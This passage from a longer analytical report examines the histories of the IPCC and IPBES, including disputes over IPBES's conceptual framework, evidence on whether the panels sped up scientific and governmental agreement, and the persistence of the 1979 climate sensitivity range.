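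Governments might instead have started on a treaty straight after the Villach meeting of 1985. Agrawala thinks the science was at least as strong as the ozone science had been when governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the acid rain science had been when they signed a treaty in 1979. But a climate treaty lacked political support. Any serious response would affect energy use, and therefore whole economies. No coalition of influential governments was pushing for a treaty, as one had for ozone and acid rain. The Villach experts came mostly from rich countries and did not represent governments.

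This persuasively explains why nobody signed a treaty in 1985, but it is weaker evidence that the IPCC made the difference by 1992. By then, governments had also agreed the Montreal Protocol, and the public had become much more worried about the climate. The convention that governments signed in 1992 set only a non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels. The IPCC may deserve more credit for the number of countries that signed than for what they promised.

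Another possibility was to keep the Advisory Group. Agrawala thinks it was bound to fail because it was designed with no budget, no specific mandate and no link to governments. But governments could have fixed these problems without becoming members. They could have paid for a large panel of experts and required it to report to them, much as NASA and its partners had organised the 1985 ozone assessment.

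Agrawala's answer draws on Peter Usher, who advised Tolba during the ozone talks. Usher said that scientists could run the early ozone assessments quietly because ozone became political only later, whereas climate change "was born in politics". He also told Franz that governments distrusted the Advisory Group and wanted their own scientists involved. The Department of Energy's behaviour fits this, since an official who rejected one expert report because no officials had written it would probably have rejected a longer one too. Still, much of this evidence comes from Usher, a UNEP official who helped set up such bodies, and from an American department with a rival assessment to defend. It shows that an expert panel would have met resistance in 1988, but not that the panel would have failed or that governments needed to approve the summaries line by line to trust them.

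Agrawala also asks whether governments could have founded the IPCC sooner. WMO had set up expert panels on climate in 1974 and 1975, but the evidence was too sketchy to interest policymakers. He thinks the first real opportunity came after the 1985 meeting, when scientists from many countries first agreed that the problem was serious. But if Franz is right, scientists had known since 1979 most of what they said in 1985. A panel founded in 1980 could have reported much the same physics, with the same admission that nobody had yet detected the warming. WMO had asked the World Climate Conference of 1979 whether ministers should meet to take action, but the participants recommended more research.

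## Biodiversity: how IPBES was founded and argued over its terms

Governments signed a treaty on biodiversity in 1992 but didn't found a scientific panel for it, IPBES, until 2012. By then hardly anyone in the negotiations doubted that people were wiping out species. Waiting for scientists to agree didn't spare the panel from fights over framing. Its members and experts argued for more than a year over a diagram with six boxes, and researchers were still arguing about the label on one box in 2018.

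### What scientists agreed on by 2012

The Convention on Biological Diversity defines biodiversity as variety within species, between species and of ecosystems. *Between Nowhere and Everywhere* (Borie 2016), a study of IPBES based on interviews and observation of its meetings, quotes the writer David Takacs's view that conservation biologists spread the term "biodiversity" specifically to change how people thought about nature.

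Both the hazard and the harm already done were clear before IPBES was founded. People had converted roughly half of the Earth's surface to their own uses, and many biologists thought a sixth mass extinction had begun. A statement on the creation of IPBES, published by IISD, treats the "accelerating worldwide loss of biodiversity" as an established fact.

Measuring the harm was more difficult. Climate scientists can express much of their problem in parts per million and degrees, but biodiversity has no such unit. Counting species isn't enough, because a valley that loses a rare frog and gains five common weeds has more species, but few biologists would call that an improvement. In 2010 New Zealand warned other governments that they would struggle to meet new targets without credible, simple and standardised measurements. People also disagreed about why the losses mattered and whether to put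 a price on them.

### Two assessments without member states

UNEP published a Global Biodiversity Assessment in 1995. Scientists wrote it without a mandate from the governments that had signed the convention, and those governments made little use of it.

The next attempt was the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which ran from 2001 to 2005 and involved more than 1,360 experts. *Science for the sustainable use of ecosystem services* describes the original idea as something like the IPCC for ecosystems, but it had no plenary of governments to approve its text. Its central term was "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from ecosystems. It sorted them into four classes:

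- provisioning services, such as food;
- regulating services, such as flood control;
- cultural services, such as recreation;
- supporting services, such as the cycling of nutrients, on which the others depend.

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who had worked on the ozone assessments, co-chaired the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. He said in Scientific American's *The Battle for the Soul of Biodiversity* (2018) that ecologists had deliberately chosen economic language to reach politicians. This worked, and in 2006 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity encouraged countries to use the assessment's framework in their own studies. The economist Richard Norgaard, quoted in *Why does Faithful Epistemic Representation Matter for Management Practices?*, writes that in about 15 years the "eye-opening metaphor" of ecosystem services became a dominant model for environmental policy.

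So when governments came to design a panel, a framing was already in place, and many researchers had built their work on it.

### Why governments hesitated

At a conference in Paris in January 2005, the French president, Jacques Chirac, backed a proposal for an international body of experts on biodiversity. Its supporters then consulted governments and scientists region by region and got different answers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 June 2010* (2010). Participants in Beijing wanted an independent intergovernmental panel, those in Geneva discussed a "network of networks", and those in Papua New Guinea preferred a body run by civil society. In November 2007 the organisers declined to recommend any new institution and asked UNEP to call a meeting of governments. UNEP called three, in Malaysia in 2008, Kenya in 2009 and Busan, South Korea, in June 2010.

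The delay was partly because biodiversity doesn't look like a global problem the way climate does. Carbon dioxide warms every country, whoever emits it. The economist Pavan Sukhdev asked in Scientific American why China should care about India's tigers, or India about China's pandas.

Sovereignty was more sensitive, because most of the countries with the most species are developing countries, which regard those species as their own natural resources. They were negotiating separately over who should profit when a foreign company makes a drug or a seed from one of their plants. Some feared that experts from rich countries, where agribusiness has a strong lobby, would dominate a panel and weaken agreements on sharing these profits or on genetically modified organisms.

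Developing countries also had fewer experts to send. At Busan, China stressed that they lacked capacity. But this gap led others to support a panel. The African Group backed one strongly, and Gabon and Ethiopia hoped it would narrow the scientific gap between rich and poor countries. Delegates therefore asked the new body to identify what training and resources countries needed and help find money for them, a job the IPCC did not have. Later, governments also gave each of the five UN regions five seats on the body's panel of experts.

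Much of the Busan meeting was about who could put questions to the panel. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States wanted it to take up "emerging" issues. Brazil, China, Iran and Indonesia objected that deciding what counted as emerging was already a policy choice. Ghana suspected them of stalling. Everyone accepted Colombia's wording, "new topics identified by science and as decided upon by the plenary", which let scientists propose a new subject but left governments to decide whether the panel assessed it.

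On the last evening, the 232 delegates from 85 countries agreed that governments should establish a panel, though Cuba and Nicaragua objected. That December the UN General Assembly took note of the decision but, as IPBES stresses in its history, did not make the panel a UN body. More than 90 governments founded it in Panama City in April 2012. Watson, who chaired the meeting, said "Biodiversity won!", according to IUCN's *Top global platform on biodiversity and its benefits established* (2012).

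### How Mother Earth got into the diagram

Before the first assessment, the founders wanted a conceptual framework, a shared set of terms like the one Ho and colleagues later suggested for AI. Thirty-one invited experts met in Paris in October 2012 to draft it. Almost all had doctorates, and many had worked in the same research programmes or on the Millennium Assessment.

Their diagram deliberately left out intrinsic value, the idea that nature has worth apart from any human use or perception of it. One participant told Borie that people can only perceive nature from a human perspective, so there was no practical way to work with a value outside it.

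The draft went out for comment, and Bolivia rejected it. Diego Pacheco, who led the Bolivian delegation, was an anthropologist who had studied with Elinor Ostrom, known for her work on how communities manage shared resources. Bolivia argued that the draft represented only modern Western society and was biased towards "the commodification of nature". Its own proposal began with Mother Earth, which Bolivian law had recognised in 2010 as a living being with rights. Bolivia also wanted public bodies, not private markets, to provide environmental goods. Its objections were the strongest, but commenters from Germany, Britain, Japan and New Zealand also found the draft too utilitarian.

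Researchers who used the idea of ecosystem services were baffled, because they saw it as a neutral way of saying that people get things from nature. They considered "Mother Earth" a political slogan, while the Bolivians thought the same of "ecosystem services". Borie observes that each side refused the other's term for this reason.

IPBES decides matters of substance by consensus, so the experts couldn't outvote Bolivia. A second workshop met in Cape Town in August 2013, this time with experts nominated by governments. Pacheco attended, but only three of the Paris experts returned. Three people represented Indigenous and local knowledge: an officer of the convention's secretariat, a researcher at an Australian science agency and an officer of the UN University. Borie reasonably doubts that their view of nature differed much from the other participants'.

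The participants still couldn't agree on shared words, so they gave each box a general heading in black, scientific terms in green, and terms from other knowledge systems in blue. Governments adopted the result in Antalya, Turkey, in December 2013. On the first day there, *IPBES Day 1* (Pe'er, 2013) warned readers that a body named after biodiversity and ecosystem services now started from "Nature".

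### The six boxes

| Heading in black | What it covers | Examples in green | Examples in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | The natural world, especially its living variety | Biodiversity and ecosystems | Mother Earth, systems of life |
| Nature's benefits to people | What people gain from nature, and what they lose to it | Ecosystem goods and services | Nature's gifts |
| Good quality of life | A fulfilled human life, as each society sees it | Human well-being | Living in harmony with nature |
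| Anthropogenic assets | Knowledge, technology, money, buildings | | |
| Direct drivers | What changes nature directly, such as pollution or an earthquake | | |
| Institutions, governance and other indirect drivers | Laws, land rights, treaties, economic policies | | |

Arrows connect the boxes. Pollination, the subject of one of the first two IPBES assessments, shows how a chain of causes might run through them:

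1. A government subsidises a crop, which is an institution at work.
2. Farmers clear hedges and spray more pesticide. These are direct drivers.
3. Wild bees decline, which is a change in nature.
4. Orchards bear less fruit, so nature's benefits shrink. The harvest also depends on human assets, such as hired beehives and the farmers' skill.
5. People eat worse or earn less, and their quality of life falls.
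6. If they mind enough, they press the government to change the subsidy, and the chain starts again.

Social scientists had fought to put institutions in the middle of the diagram, where some ecologists wanted nature. They argued that counting bees is of little use without asking why farmers spray pesticides. Díaz, Demissew and colleagues (2015) make a similar point in *A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People*. Scientific reviews of pollinator decline had mostly studied pesticides, disease and lost habitat, and the framework was meant to get experts to examine the causes behind them.

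Díaz and Demissew had co-chaired the Cape Town workshop. They and their co-authors compare the framework to the Rosetta Stone because it sets different vocabularies side by side. The comparison slightly overstates the likeness, since the stone carries one decree in three scripts, while "ecosystem" and a being with rights are different concepts. Díaz and colleagues concede that such concepts probably can't be matched perfectly, and say they wanted enough common ground for people to work together.

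Borie is more doubtful. The colours suggest that science and Indigenous knowledge are two separate blocks, which many scholars dispute, and they may have moved the conflict elsewhere without ending it. Yet one expert who called the framework partly "a political solution" also told her, "actually now I quite like it". *Participation and inclusiveness in the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Platform*, a review of research on IPBES, finds a wider tension between the platform's demand for diversity and its aim of consensus. In Antalya, delegates got round this tension by agreeing on a diagram without settling what its words meant.

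### What Indigenous and local knowledge added

The framework could easily have left out traditional knowledge. At Busan, Argentina, supported by Brazil, Peru, Colombia and others, had opposed listing it among the sources the panel would share. They said the meeting had no mandate to decide on behalf of Indigenous communities, and they worried about prejudging the separate talks on sharing profits. The final principles did mention traditional knowledge.

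IPBES later set up a task force on the subject, and held discussions with Indigenous people and local practitioners as well as reviewing published work. In discussions for its 2016 pollination report, participants described duties that people owe to bees, and forms of local government that depend on bees and butterflies staying in the landscape. In the report's summary, governments agreed that strengthening traditional governance and land rights was one way to protect pollinators. In Europe and Central Asia, local accounts showed that the same predators could harm herders by killing livestock and help them by clearing away carcasses, a complication that earlier national assessments had not considered.

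Both examples come from people who worked on the assessments, but they show Indigenous and local knowledge affecting what the reports covered and recommended, not just adding a blue label to a diagram.

### The dispute of 2018

Governments soon renamed the second box. At the fifth plenary, in 2017, they changed "nature's benefits to people" to "nature's contributions to people" to make clear that the box included harms such as disease, as Díaz, Pascual and colleagues explain in *An inclusive approach to assess nature's contributions to people*. In January 2018, 30 authors defended the change in the journal Science. They included Watson, by then the chair of IPBES, and its executive secretary, Anne Larigauderie.

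*Assessing nature's contributions to people*, by Díaz, Pascual and colleagues, criticises how researchers used the concept of ecosystem services, not its original definition, which was broad. Ecologists worked out how much of a service an ecosystem supplied, and economists estimated its value in money, because both already had the tools to do so. Many social scientists and Indigenous people stayed away, which narrowed the work and led more of them to stay away. In time, some began to oppose the whole idea, fearing that it would turn nature into a commodity.

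Díaz and colleagues offered two ways to report contributions. The "generalizing" one has 18 categories for use anywhere, in three overlapping groups: material, non-material and regulating. Culture is no longer a separate category, since it affects how people value all the others. Food, for example, provides calories but can also be part of a wedding feast. The "context-specific" one lets a community describe its relations with nature, for instance around a sacred tree or a fishing season, without fitting them into the 18 categories. Díaz and colleagues expected this to make assessments more legitimate, and therefore more likely to influence policy.

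Leon Braat, the editor-in-chief of the journal Ecosystem Services, replied with Braat (2018), *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people" would not have been accepted in Ecosystem Services*. The five are roughly these:

- The authors ignored decades of work. Of 216 references in their supplement, four came from Braat's journal.
- Social science was already there. More than half of the journal's 650-odd papers since 2012 dealt with social aspects.
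- So was culture, in dozens of papers.
- The new term was an old plain-language explanation of ecosystem services, and researchers already wrote of "disservices" when nature did harm.
- Nobody had shown that policymakers would use the new term more.

Braat was defending a journal and a field, but the count of papers is a good answer to the claim that social scientists had largely been left out. It is weaker on Indigenous knowledge, where Braat could cite only a "small but increasing number" of papers. The last objection seems right, because the Science paper gives reasons to expect more influence on policy but doesn't compare the two terms in practice.

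Kenter (2018), in *IPBES*, instead criticizes the new term for changing too little. Both terms describe a one-way flow from nature to people. That leaves out what people do for nature, such as the herding and coppicing on which many European species depend. It also encourages officials to list nature's contributions, work out how each policy would change them, and pick the policy with the best total. This is the economic reasoning that the critics of ecosystem services had wanted to escape.

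Kenter even finds "contribution" worse than "service" in one respect, because "service" implies that somebody wants it. A company could fence off a rainforest to offset damage elsewhere and call the result a contribution, regardless of what people living nearby needed. Kenter would instead put people's values at the centre and treat ecosystem services as one of several ways to describe how people live from, in and with nature.

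Others saw no need to choose between the two approaches. Peterson, Harmackova and colleagues (2018), in *Welcoming different perspectives in IPBES*, wanted room for more than one. Bernardo Strassburg, who had helped write the IPBES guide on values, called the two approaches "mutually reinforcing" in a letter reproduced by PUC-Rio, a Brazilian university.

The quarrel was also about the role of economics. The pollination report valued the crops that depend on animal pollinators at up to $577 billion, and it had a chapter on economics. According to Scientific American, little of the economics reached the summary. Sukhdev and others wanted economics to be prominent, but the IPBES leadership thought this would favour one branch of economics over other disciplines and over values that have no price. Rudolf de Groot, who chaired a network of some 3,000 researchers on ecosystem services, said its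 members felt banned. Díaz answered that there was "absolutely no ban". In June 2018 Watson called governments to a meeting in Bonn, and the 49 that came, out of 129 members, supported the new approach. De Groot's network complained that it had not been invited.

### A new framing, partly imposed

IPBES was able to change its framing. It took its name from ecosystem services, adopted "nature's benefits" the year after its founding, and had replaced that with "nature's contributions" by 2017. The consensus rule, which on the sceptics' account should have protected the old terms, in this case helped to change them, because a country that disliked the established framing could block the diagram until it changed.

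The new framing was also partly imposed. Bolivia's veto had forced the first change, and by 2018 the panel's leaders and member governments were settling the terms over the objections of many researchers who had to work with them. But "ecosystem services" stayed in the diagram, in green, and in the panel's name. If Kenter is right, the older idea of a flow from nature to people also survived under a new label.

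The framing changed because different people had joined the discussion, some of whom could say no. New evidence about species played almost no part. IPBES is therefore weak evidence about whether a panel can correct a framing that new findings have made outdated, but it does show that people can agree on harm without agreeing on how to describe it. Delegates who accepted that species were vanishing still disagreed about whether a forest provides services or has rights, and more data on extinction would not have settled that.

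Waiting may have made the dispute harder to settle. Governments took no part in choosing the terms of the Millennium Assessment, and by the time they founded IPBES, thousands of researchers had careers, journals and policy advice that depended on those terms. Bolivia's objection did not depend on any discovery made after 1992, so a panel founded in the 1990s would probably have had the same argument about values, but before so many people had a stake in one answer.

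## Did the panels bring agreement sooner?

Advocates of an early panel expect it to help scientists and governments agree sooner. The IPCC is the best test of this because its scientists have assessed much the same question, whether people are warming the planet, six times in 31 years.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

In 1990 the IPCC's scientists were certain that greenhouse gases would warm the surface, but they couldn't tell whether the warming had begun. IPCC (2007) later noted that the first report had contained "little observational evidence" of a detectable human influence. The wording became stronger with each report after the first.

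| Year | What the scientists concluded | What the claim was about |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural | Whether anyone could detect a human influence |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" | The same |
| 2001 | People "likely" caused more than half of the warming since about 1950 (at least a two-in-three chance) | How much of the warming people had caused |
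| 2007 | The same, now "very likely" (at least 90%) | The same |
| 2013 | The same, now "extremely likely" (at least 95%) | The same |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Whether people had caused any warming |

Common Dreams (2013) lists the IPCC's statements up to 2013, and Nuclear Engineering International quotes the one from 2021, which is sometimes dated too early. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026), for example, dates the "unequivocal" finding of a human cause to 2007. That year, the IPCC used the word only for the warming itself, as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out.

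Part of the jump to "unequivocal" comes from a change in the claim, because it is easier to establish that people have caused some warming than that they have caused most of it. The three middle reports, however, make roughly the same claim, and its minimum odds rose from 2 to 1 in 2001 to 9 to 1 in 2007 and 19 to 1 in 2013.

### What else changed in those years

In 1990, scientists expected unequivocal detection of human-caused warming to take "a decade or more", because the warming had to grow until it stood out from natural variation. Suppose natural swings can move the global temperature by 0.3°C either way, while people add 0.2°C per decade. After ten years the human part is smaller than the swings, but after thirty years it is twice as large. Researchers could have reached the same conclusion from the same temperature records without the IPCC.

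Measurements and models also improved. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025), a study based on interviews with IPCC authors, describes exponential growth in the number of climate studies. Governments paid for much of this research, including its satellites and supercomputers. Scientists also organised outside the panel. According to *3.1: Introduction*, part of an American climate assessment, many new methods for identifying the causes of climate change came from the International Detection and Attribution Group, whose members have worked together since 1995.

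Research funding is the hardest of these factors to separate from the panel's influence. If governments spent more on research because the IPCC's reports worried them, the panel deserves some indirect credit for what that research achieved, but it deserves none if they would have spent the money anyway.

### How one could tell the difference

It is hard to tell whether the IPCC brought agreement sooner, because nobody can compare this history with one in which governments founded no panel. The order of events doesn't help much either. The IPCC reviews published work, so the papers behind a conclusion nearly always come out before the report that adopts it.

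Repeated surveys of scientists would be more useful. If the panel brought agreement sooner, scientists who worked on a report, or who came from countries with many authors, should have moved towards its conclusions faster than other similar scientists. The difference should have appeared after they joined, since the panel may have picked people who already agreed.

Bremer and Wagner give an example of how the IPCC steers research. Critics had suggested that recent warming might be an ordinary fluctuation, and specialists in past climates took up the question and showed that it wasn't. But the critics were arguing in public, so somebody would probably have answered them without a panel. Faster growth in research on gaps that only the IPCC had named would be better evidence.

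The panel may even have delayed agreement in public. Bremer and Wagner find that its authors favour highly certain findings and leave the more extreme model results out of the reports. If so, a government that relied on the reports would have learned about some dangers later than a scientist who read the journals.

### Did the IPCC turn climate science into one field?

The IPCC may also have helped less directly, by bringing researchers into a single field whose members could agree or disagree about the same things. Climate change involves oceanographers, ecologists, economists and many others, who in the 1980s had little reason to read each other's work.

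Bremer and Wagner's interviews with nine IPCC authors in late 2024 and early 2025 give some support to the idea that the panels brought agreement sooner. The leading researchers who write the reports often go on to study the questions they marked as open. The IPCC also used the money from its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize to fund scholarships.

The IPCC probably gave the disciplines that study climate a common task and deadline without merging them. Bremer and Wagner still describe climate scientists as a set of sub-communities in different disciplines. The IPCC's working groups have sometimes divided the world into regions differently, which makes their findings harder to compare. The Villach meetings had also brought biologists and climate modellers together before the IPCC existed.

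Most of the nine had also never shared the sceptics' doubts. Authors involved from the beginning often held that scientists already knew the basic outline of climate change by 1990, and for them the agreement came before the panel. The nine are an unusual group. Five worked on the physical science and four had contributed to all six assessments, and researchers who stayed unconvinced would have been less likely to keep volunteering.

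### The three panels compared

| | What experts agreed on at the founding | What changed minds later | What the panel plausibly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (UNEP's committee 1977, treaty panels 1989) | In 1977, that CFCs might be dangerous. By 1989, that they had damaged the ozone layer | The ozone hole, flights into it, and a new analysis of old measurements | Before the treaty, coordination and short reviews. Afterwards, evidence that industry could stop using CFCs much faster |
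| Climate (IPCC, 1988) | That greenhouse gases would warm the planet | Three more decades of warming, longer records, better models | An account of the science that governments had accepted, and a list of open questions |
| Biodiversity (IPBES, 2012) | That people were wiping out species | On the losses, little needed to change. On the terms, new participants who could block a text | A wider vocabulary, and more use of Indigenous and local knowledge |

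None of the three panels was the main reason scientists came to accept that a harm was real. Measurements persuaded them on ozone and climate, and IPBES was set up after the question was settled. Of the expert bodies in these histories, the Ozone Trends Panel probably did the most to change scientists' minds. It did so in 1988 by re-examining the measurements, which a panel that only reviews published papers can't do.

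The panels seem to have done more to help governments accept scientists' conclusions than to help scientists agree. Agrawala's view that an expert group with no link to governments would have failed supports this, though the evidence for that view is partial. Advocates of an early panel therefore have a better case if they promise agreement on the science among governments rather than among scientists.

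### Does agreement among scientists move governments?

Haas thought experts have more influence on policy when they agree. If so, governments should have argued less about climate science as it became more certain. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) tested this with records of the sessions where governments approve the IPCC's summaries.

Hai, a political scientist at New York University, expected governments to argue about the science in whatever way helped them in climate negotiations. Two conflicts seemed most likely. Large polluters might want weaker conclusions than small, vulnerable countries, because weak conclusions justify smaller cuts. Or the large polluters might fight each other over who should make the cuts. Countries that industrialised long ago, such as the United States and Britain, prefer to talk about today's emissions, while China, India and Brazil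 prefer to talk about past emissions.

The data cover the 574 statements in six summaries, three each from the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, recorded which countries asked for changes to a statement and which objected to those changes. Hai counted countries that asked for a change as opposing the scientists' draft, countries that objected to the change as supporting the draft, and silent countries as in between.

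Hai then scored each pair of countries on each statement. For example, India and Saudi Arabia proposed a change to one statement, and New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland opposed it. India and Saudi Arabia would score 100 for agreeing, and India and Britain −100 for disagreeing. A pair that didn't interact scored 0. Hai counted only countries that had taken part at least twice, which left 86 countries, or 3,655 pairs.

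From each country's record, Hai estimated its position on a single line, with Germany near one end and Saudi Arabia near the other. Two things might predict where a country stood:

- How it voted in the UN General Assembly between 2007 and 2013, which political scientists use to measure support for an international order led by the United States. This explained 48% of the variation.
- Its total greenhouse gas emissions. These explained 13%.

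Each percentage is a share of the variation that the other measure left unexplained, so the two can't be added to get 61%. Together, the measures explained about half of the variation. The main division was between large polluters such as the United States and India, which were far apart. Most small countries were in the middle, probably because their delegations had too few people to speak often.

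### Why certainty changed the argument

Hai expected countries with opposing views in the UN to clash less over uncertain statements than over certain ones. When a finding is uncertain, China and the United States can both benefit by asking for wording that stresses the doubt, and neither has to accept more of the blame. Once the finding is firm, scientists can refuse such a change, and the governments can argue only about who is responsible.

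The panels brought agreement sooner, but only slightly. The more two countries differed in their UN voting, the more they disagreed about the science, and this effect was weaker for statements that the scientists had marked as uncertain. (The article's text once calls the key coefficient negative, but the results table lists it as positive, and the argument works only if it is positive.) For the countries furthest apart in UN voting, the agreement score was only 0.37 points higher for the most uncertain statements than for the most certain ones, on the scale from −100 to 100, and even that estimate was noisy.

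For scale, the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements, disagreed on 22 and didn't interact on the other 538, so their average score was −800/574, or about −1.4. A rise of 0.37 would mean roughly two fewer disagreements in 574 statements. There was no support for the other prediction, that large and small polluters would clash more over uncertain science. Hai calls the evidence for the theory as a whole "mixed".

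A bigger limitation for the question of timing is that the study's earliest session was in 2013, when the IPCC was already at least 95% sure that people had caused most of the warming. Hai compared certain and uncertain statements from the same period, and did not compare 2021 with 1990. Governments plausibly argued differently when the whole field was uncertain, but these data can't show it.

The records are also incomplete. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin sometimes names a few countries and adds "and others", so Hai had to leave out the unnamed ones. UN votes reflect a country's wealth and colonial history as well as its view of the United States, so we can't tell from the 48% which of these mattered. Governments can also agree on a sentence about emissions without reducing their emissions.

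Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that governments will stop arguing once the science is certain. During the sixth assessment, China asked to replace a reference to phasing out fossil fuels with milder wording about coal and subsidies, and India and Saudi Arabia wanted the reference removed. The approved summary on cutting emissions used the term "phase-out" only once, and not about fossil fuels. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, could then claim that there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out.

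### The view that consensus is the wrong test

A few scholars reject the idea that consensus matters a great deal. Both sides of the debate about timing assume it does, since one side wants a panel to produce consensus and the other wants governments to wait for it.

Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that more research often gives each side more evidence for its position. Different disciplines study different parts of a problem, and each can produce sound findings that fit one side's values. Sarewitz proposed that people argue openly about values first, then use science to pursue the goals they choose.

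In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke contrasted decisions about a tornado with decisions about abortion. People in a tornado's path all want to survive, so a good forecast settles what to do. Information can't settle the dispute over abortion, because the people in it want different things. Pielke thought that scientists who treat the second kind of dispute like the first become campaigners, and that they would often help more by widening the range of policy options.

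In *Ozone and Climate* (2006), Reiner Grundmann concluded that ambitious policy doesn't require scientific consensus. Governments agreed to cut the main CFCs by half while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole. On climate, they set up an elaborate panel to establish a consensus but did much less.

Regardless of what scientists agreed on, governments may have done less about climate because cutting carbon dioxide affects most of the economy.

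Defenders of consensus can also reply that the delegates in Montreal shared a body of evidence, and that governments decided on a full phase-out only after scientists had established the cause. Hai cites research finding that emphasising uncertainty can weaken public support for climate policy, and notes that companies facing regulation have run campaigns to weaken support in this way. Those companies evidently thought a consensus would hurt them.

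The reply shows that consensus can help, but not that governments need it before they act. Waiting for it also has a drawback that critics of Sarewitz, Pielke and Grundmann tend to overlook. Bremer and Wagner point out that it is prudent for scientists to report mainly what they are sure of, but that a prudent government may need to act on a possible disaster precisely because nobody is sure. A panel that reports only what all its members accept could leave out the risk such a government most needs to hear about.

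### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. In the memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), he called membership contrary to American interests but didn't dispute any scientific finding. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House complained of "radical climate policies" and bodies that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength.

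A country can't formally leave the IPCC. The IPCC replied that taking part is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". In practice the United States had already stopped taking part. In February 2025 it missed the panel's session in Hangzhou, China, the first it had missed since 1988. It also nominated no authors for the next assessment and, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, paid nothing in 2025. Until then it had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel, roughly $67 million.

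American scientists mostly continued to take part. A group of universities nominated 282 people, and the IPCC accepted 63 Americans as authors, according to Harvey and Schonhardt. Far fewer scientists from federal agencies put their names forward. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that IPBES, of which the United States was a founding member, also lost money, and that in February its chair asked other governments for pledges to fill the gap.

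Bolin had expected governments to trust an assessment that their own scientists and officials had worked on. The American government had as much experience of this as any, having helped design the IPCC and attended every session for 36 years. In August 2021, it and 194 other governments approved the "unequivocal" statement. Less than four years later, under a president who calls climate change a hoax, it stopped attending. Taking part may well have persuaded the officials who attended, but different officials were in office by then.

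But this is weak evidence that the scientists failed to persuade anyone. Trump's list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a study group on lead and zinc, so the order targeted international bodies much more broadly. Robert Kopp, an IPCC author, told Harvey and Schonhardt that since the administration wasn't going to negotiate over the climate anyway, "maybe it doesn't matter much".

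### Arguing about the date

The governments that stayed now disagree about when to publish the next three IPCC reports. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three reports in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028, but others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out later.

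Bomzan (2026) sets out the case for more time in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them less than three years. Farber (2026), in *Climate Science Under Attack, in the Name of Global Equity*, thinks a coalition of fossil fuel interests wants the delay, to reduce the pressure for faster emissions cuts. That may explain Saudi Arabia's position better than Kenya's, since Kenya emits very little.

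The delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables. In all four, the report on the physical science, which covers the evidence that people are warming the planet, comes out in April or May 2028. The governments differ more over the report on cutting emissions, which could appear at any time from September 2028 to July 2029. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that in early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March.

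## Did early framings stick?

Sceptics of early panels expect them to keep outdated terms and measures because changing them would be disruptive. Two measures from climate science are old enough to test this: a range scientists first gave in 1979 for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and a conversion rate between greenhouse gases from the IPCC's first report in 1990.

### A test for lock-in

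A framing is locked in if it meets three conditions:

1. It persisted.
2. While it persisted, there was good evidence against it, or a better option was available.
3. The institution's own rules, or the people who relied on the framing, explain why it took so long to change.

A framing that meets only the first condition may simply be right. One that meets only the first two may have lasted because scientists were slow to see the problem, as ozone researchers were before any treaty panel existed.

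### The range that lasted from 1979 to 2021

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Nobody can measure it directly. Hausfather (2018) explains in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* that doubling alone would warm the planet by a bit more than 1°C. The rest of the warming depends on feedbacks such as those from water vapour and clouds, and clouds cause most of the uncertainty.

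Charney's group and the IPCC's reports gave these ranges:

| Year | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 (Charney) | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Two early climate models and physical reasoning |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Climate models |
| 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | Models, temperature records and ancient climates |
| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | The same kinds of evidence, which now disagreed |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | Several kinds of evidence, formally combined |

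In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range of warming expected from doubled carbon dioxide an "anchoring device". According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, they argued that modellers had started doubling carbon dioxide in their models as a convenient way to compare them. When modellers had to explain their results to officials, the warming from a doubling became shorthand for how much climate change to expect. Bert Bolin made the range one of his key messages to the first conference of the climate treaty's members, in Berlin in 1995. By then officials took it for a measurable property of the planet and wanted scientists to determine it more precisely.

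Modellers and officials could therefore use the same number to mean different things. Such a number might stick because any change to it would have to make sense to both groups.

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, thinks scientists made progress even though the range didn't change. He told Hausfather that Charney's group knew so little that its estimate of the uncertainty was "way, way too small". Over the next decades scientists learned more about the climate and also became more realistic about what they didn't know, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. On this view, the 2013 range was the same as the 1979 range but much better supported.

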